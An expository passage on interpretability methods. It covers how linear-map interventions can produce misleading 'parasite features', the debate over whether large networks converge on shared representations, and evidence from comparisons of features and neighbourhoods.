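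Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to anything later, so it can't affect the output. Call its value g, and let n be the quantity that controls the verb, with "is" below zero and "are" above it. A linear map can mix them:

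u = (g + n)/√2,
w = (g − n)/√2.

Suppose g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and n is −0.5 in both sentences because both subjects are singular. If we take u from the sentence about the woman and keep w from the sentence about the man, converting back gives n = 0.5, and the verb changes to "are". The intervention makes the subject's sex appear to control the verb, although it never does when the model runs normally.

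The paper calls this a parasite feature. It requires one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output, and the map connects the two. A standard search for linear maps found such features in pretrained models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Passing an intervention test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a variable to be real.

This affects how much researchers can conclude from an intervention. If they searched for a map until the swaps worked, they can conclude only that the activity contains the information and that some direction can change the output. To claim that the model has the variable, they also need evidence that the information normally has this effect. The "spider" experiment is less exposed to this problem because Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction from its average effect on the output in other texts,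 without searching for one that would change the number of legs. "Spider" also appeared in the lens before they intervened. But because the direction was still calculated from its effect on the output, it could steer the model without being the direction the model itself uses.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under every intervention doesn't show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. Locating them requires a separate assignment of parts of the network to variables.

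### Do large networks converge?

If every capable network ended up with the same ontology, the choice of method would matter less, and people might hope to recognise their own categories in it. Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed something like this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. They regard pictures and sentences as projections of one underlying reality, and expect larger and more capable networks to converge on the same statistical model of it. One reason is that networks tend towards simple solutions, and few simple solutions fit a lot of data.

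Researchers have compared language models with image networks by checking whether both place the same items close together. For example, if an image network places a photograph of a hut close to photographs of barns, a language model may place the captions of those photographs close together too. More capable language models agreed more with image networks, but the agreement was far from complete.

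Studies of single models give some related evidence. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the lens alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The model had formed one shared representation from text in two languages. Gurnee and colleagues also repeated their test of intermediate concepts on three Claude models, and the swaps worked in 54%, 70% and 70% of trials. All three models came from one company, so these results show less about networks in general.

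Image networks of different designs develop similar detectors for edges and curves, but edges are close to the best way of encoding small patches of any photograph. There is much less evidence that these networks also represent dogs or trees in similar ways.

One objection is that networks may agree because people supplied their data. Photographs mostly show medium-sized objects from angles people like, and text uses human categories throughout. Defenders reply that the hypothesis concerns networks trained on everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. But people also built the instruments that produced those data and chose what to point them at. The agreement found so far is compatible with both explanations, so it supports only the weaker claim that similar data lead networks to similar distinctions, not the claim that the world allows only one ontology.

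It is hard to tell whether two networks differ by comparing their dictionaries of features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If one network can yield different dictionaries, then finding different dictionaries for two networks doesn't show that the networks themselves differ.

Comparing neighbours has the opposite weakness, because rotating a network's activity doesn't change which items are close together. This kind of evidence suggests which things networks represent as similar, but it doesn't show that they divide their models into the same variables.

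How much a network has to compress may also matter. In a forum discussion of the hypothesis, one experimenter described training networks of the same design on two bodies of text. The network trained on the smaller one reached 97% accuracy by memorising associations, none of which carried over to new text. The larger one was too big to memorise, and accuracy fell to about 43%, but the network could sort unfamiliar novels into coherent groups without further training. This is an informal report about one design, but if it holds more widely, two networks of the same kind can end up with different ontologies because only one could memorise its training text.
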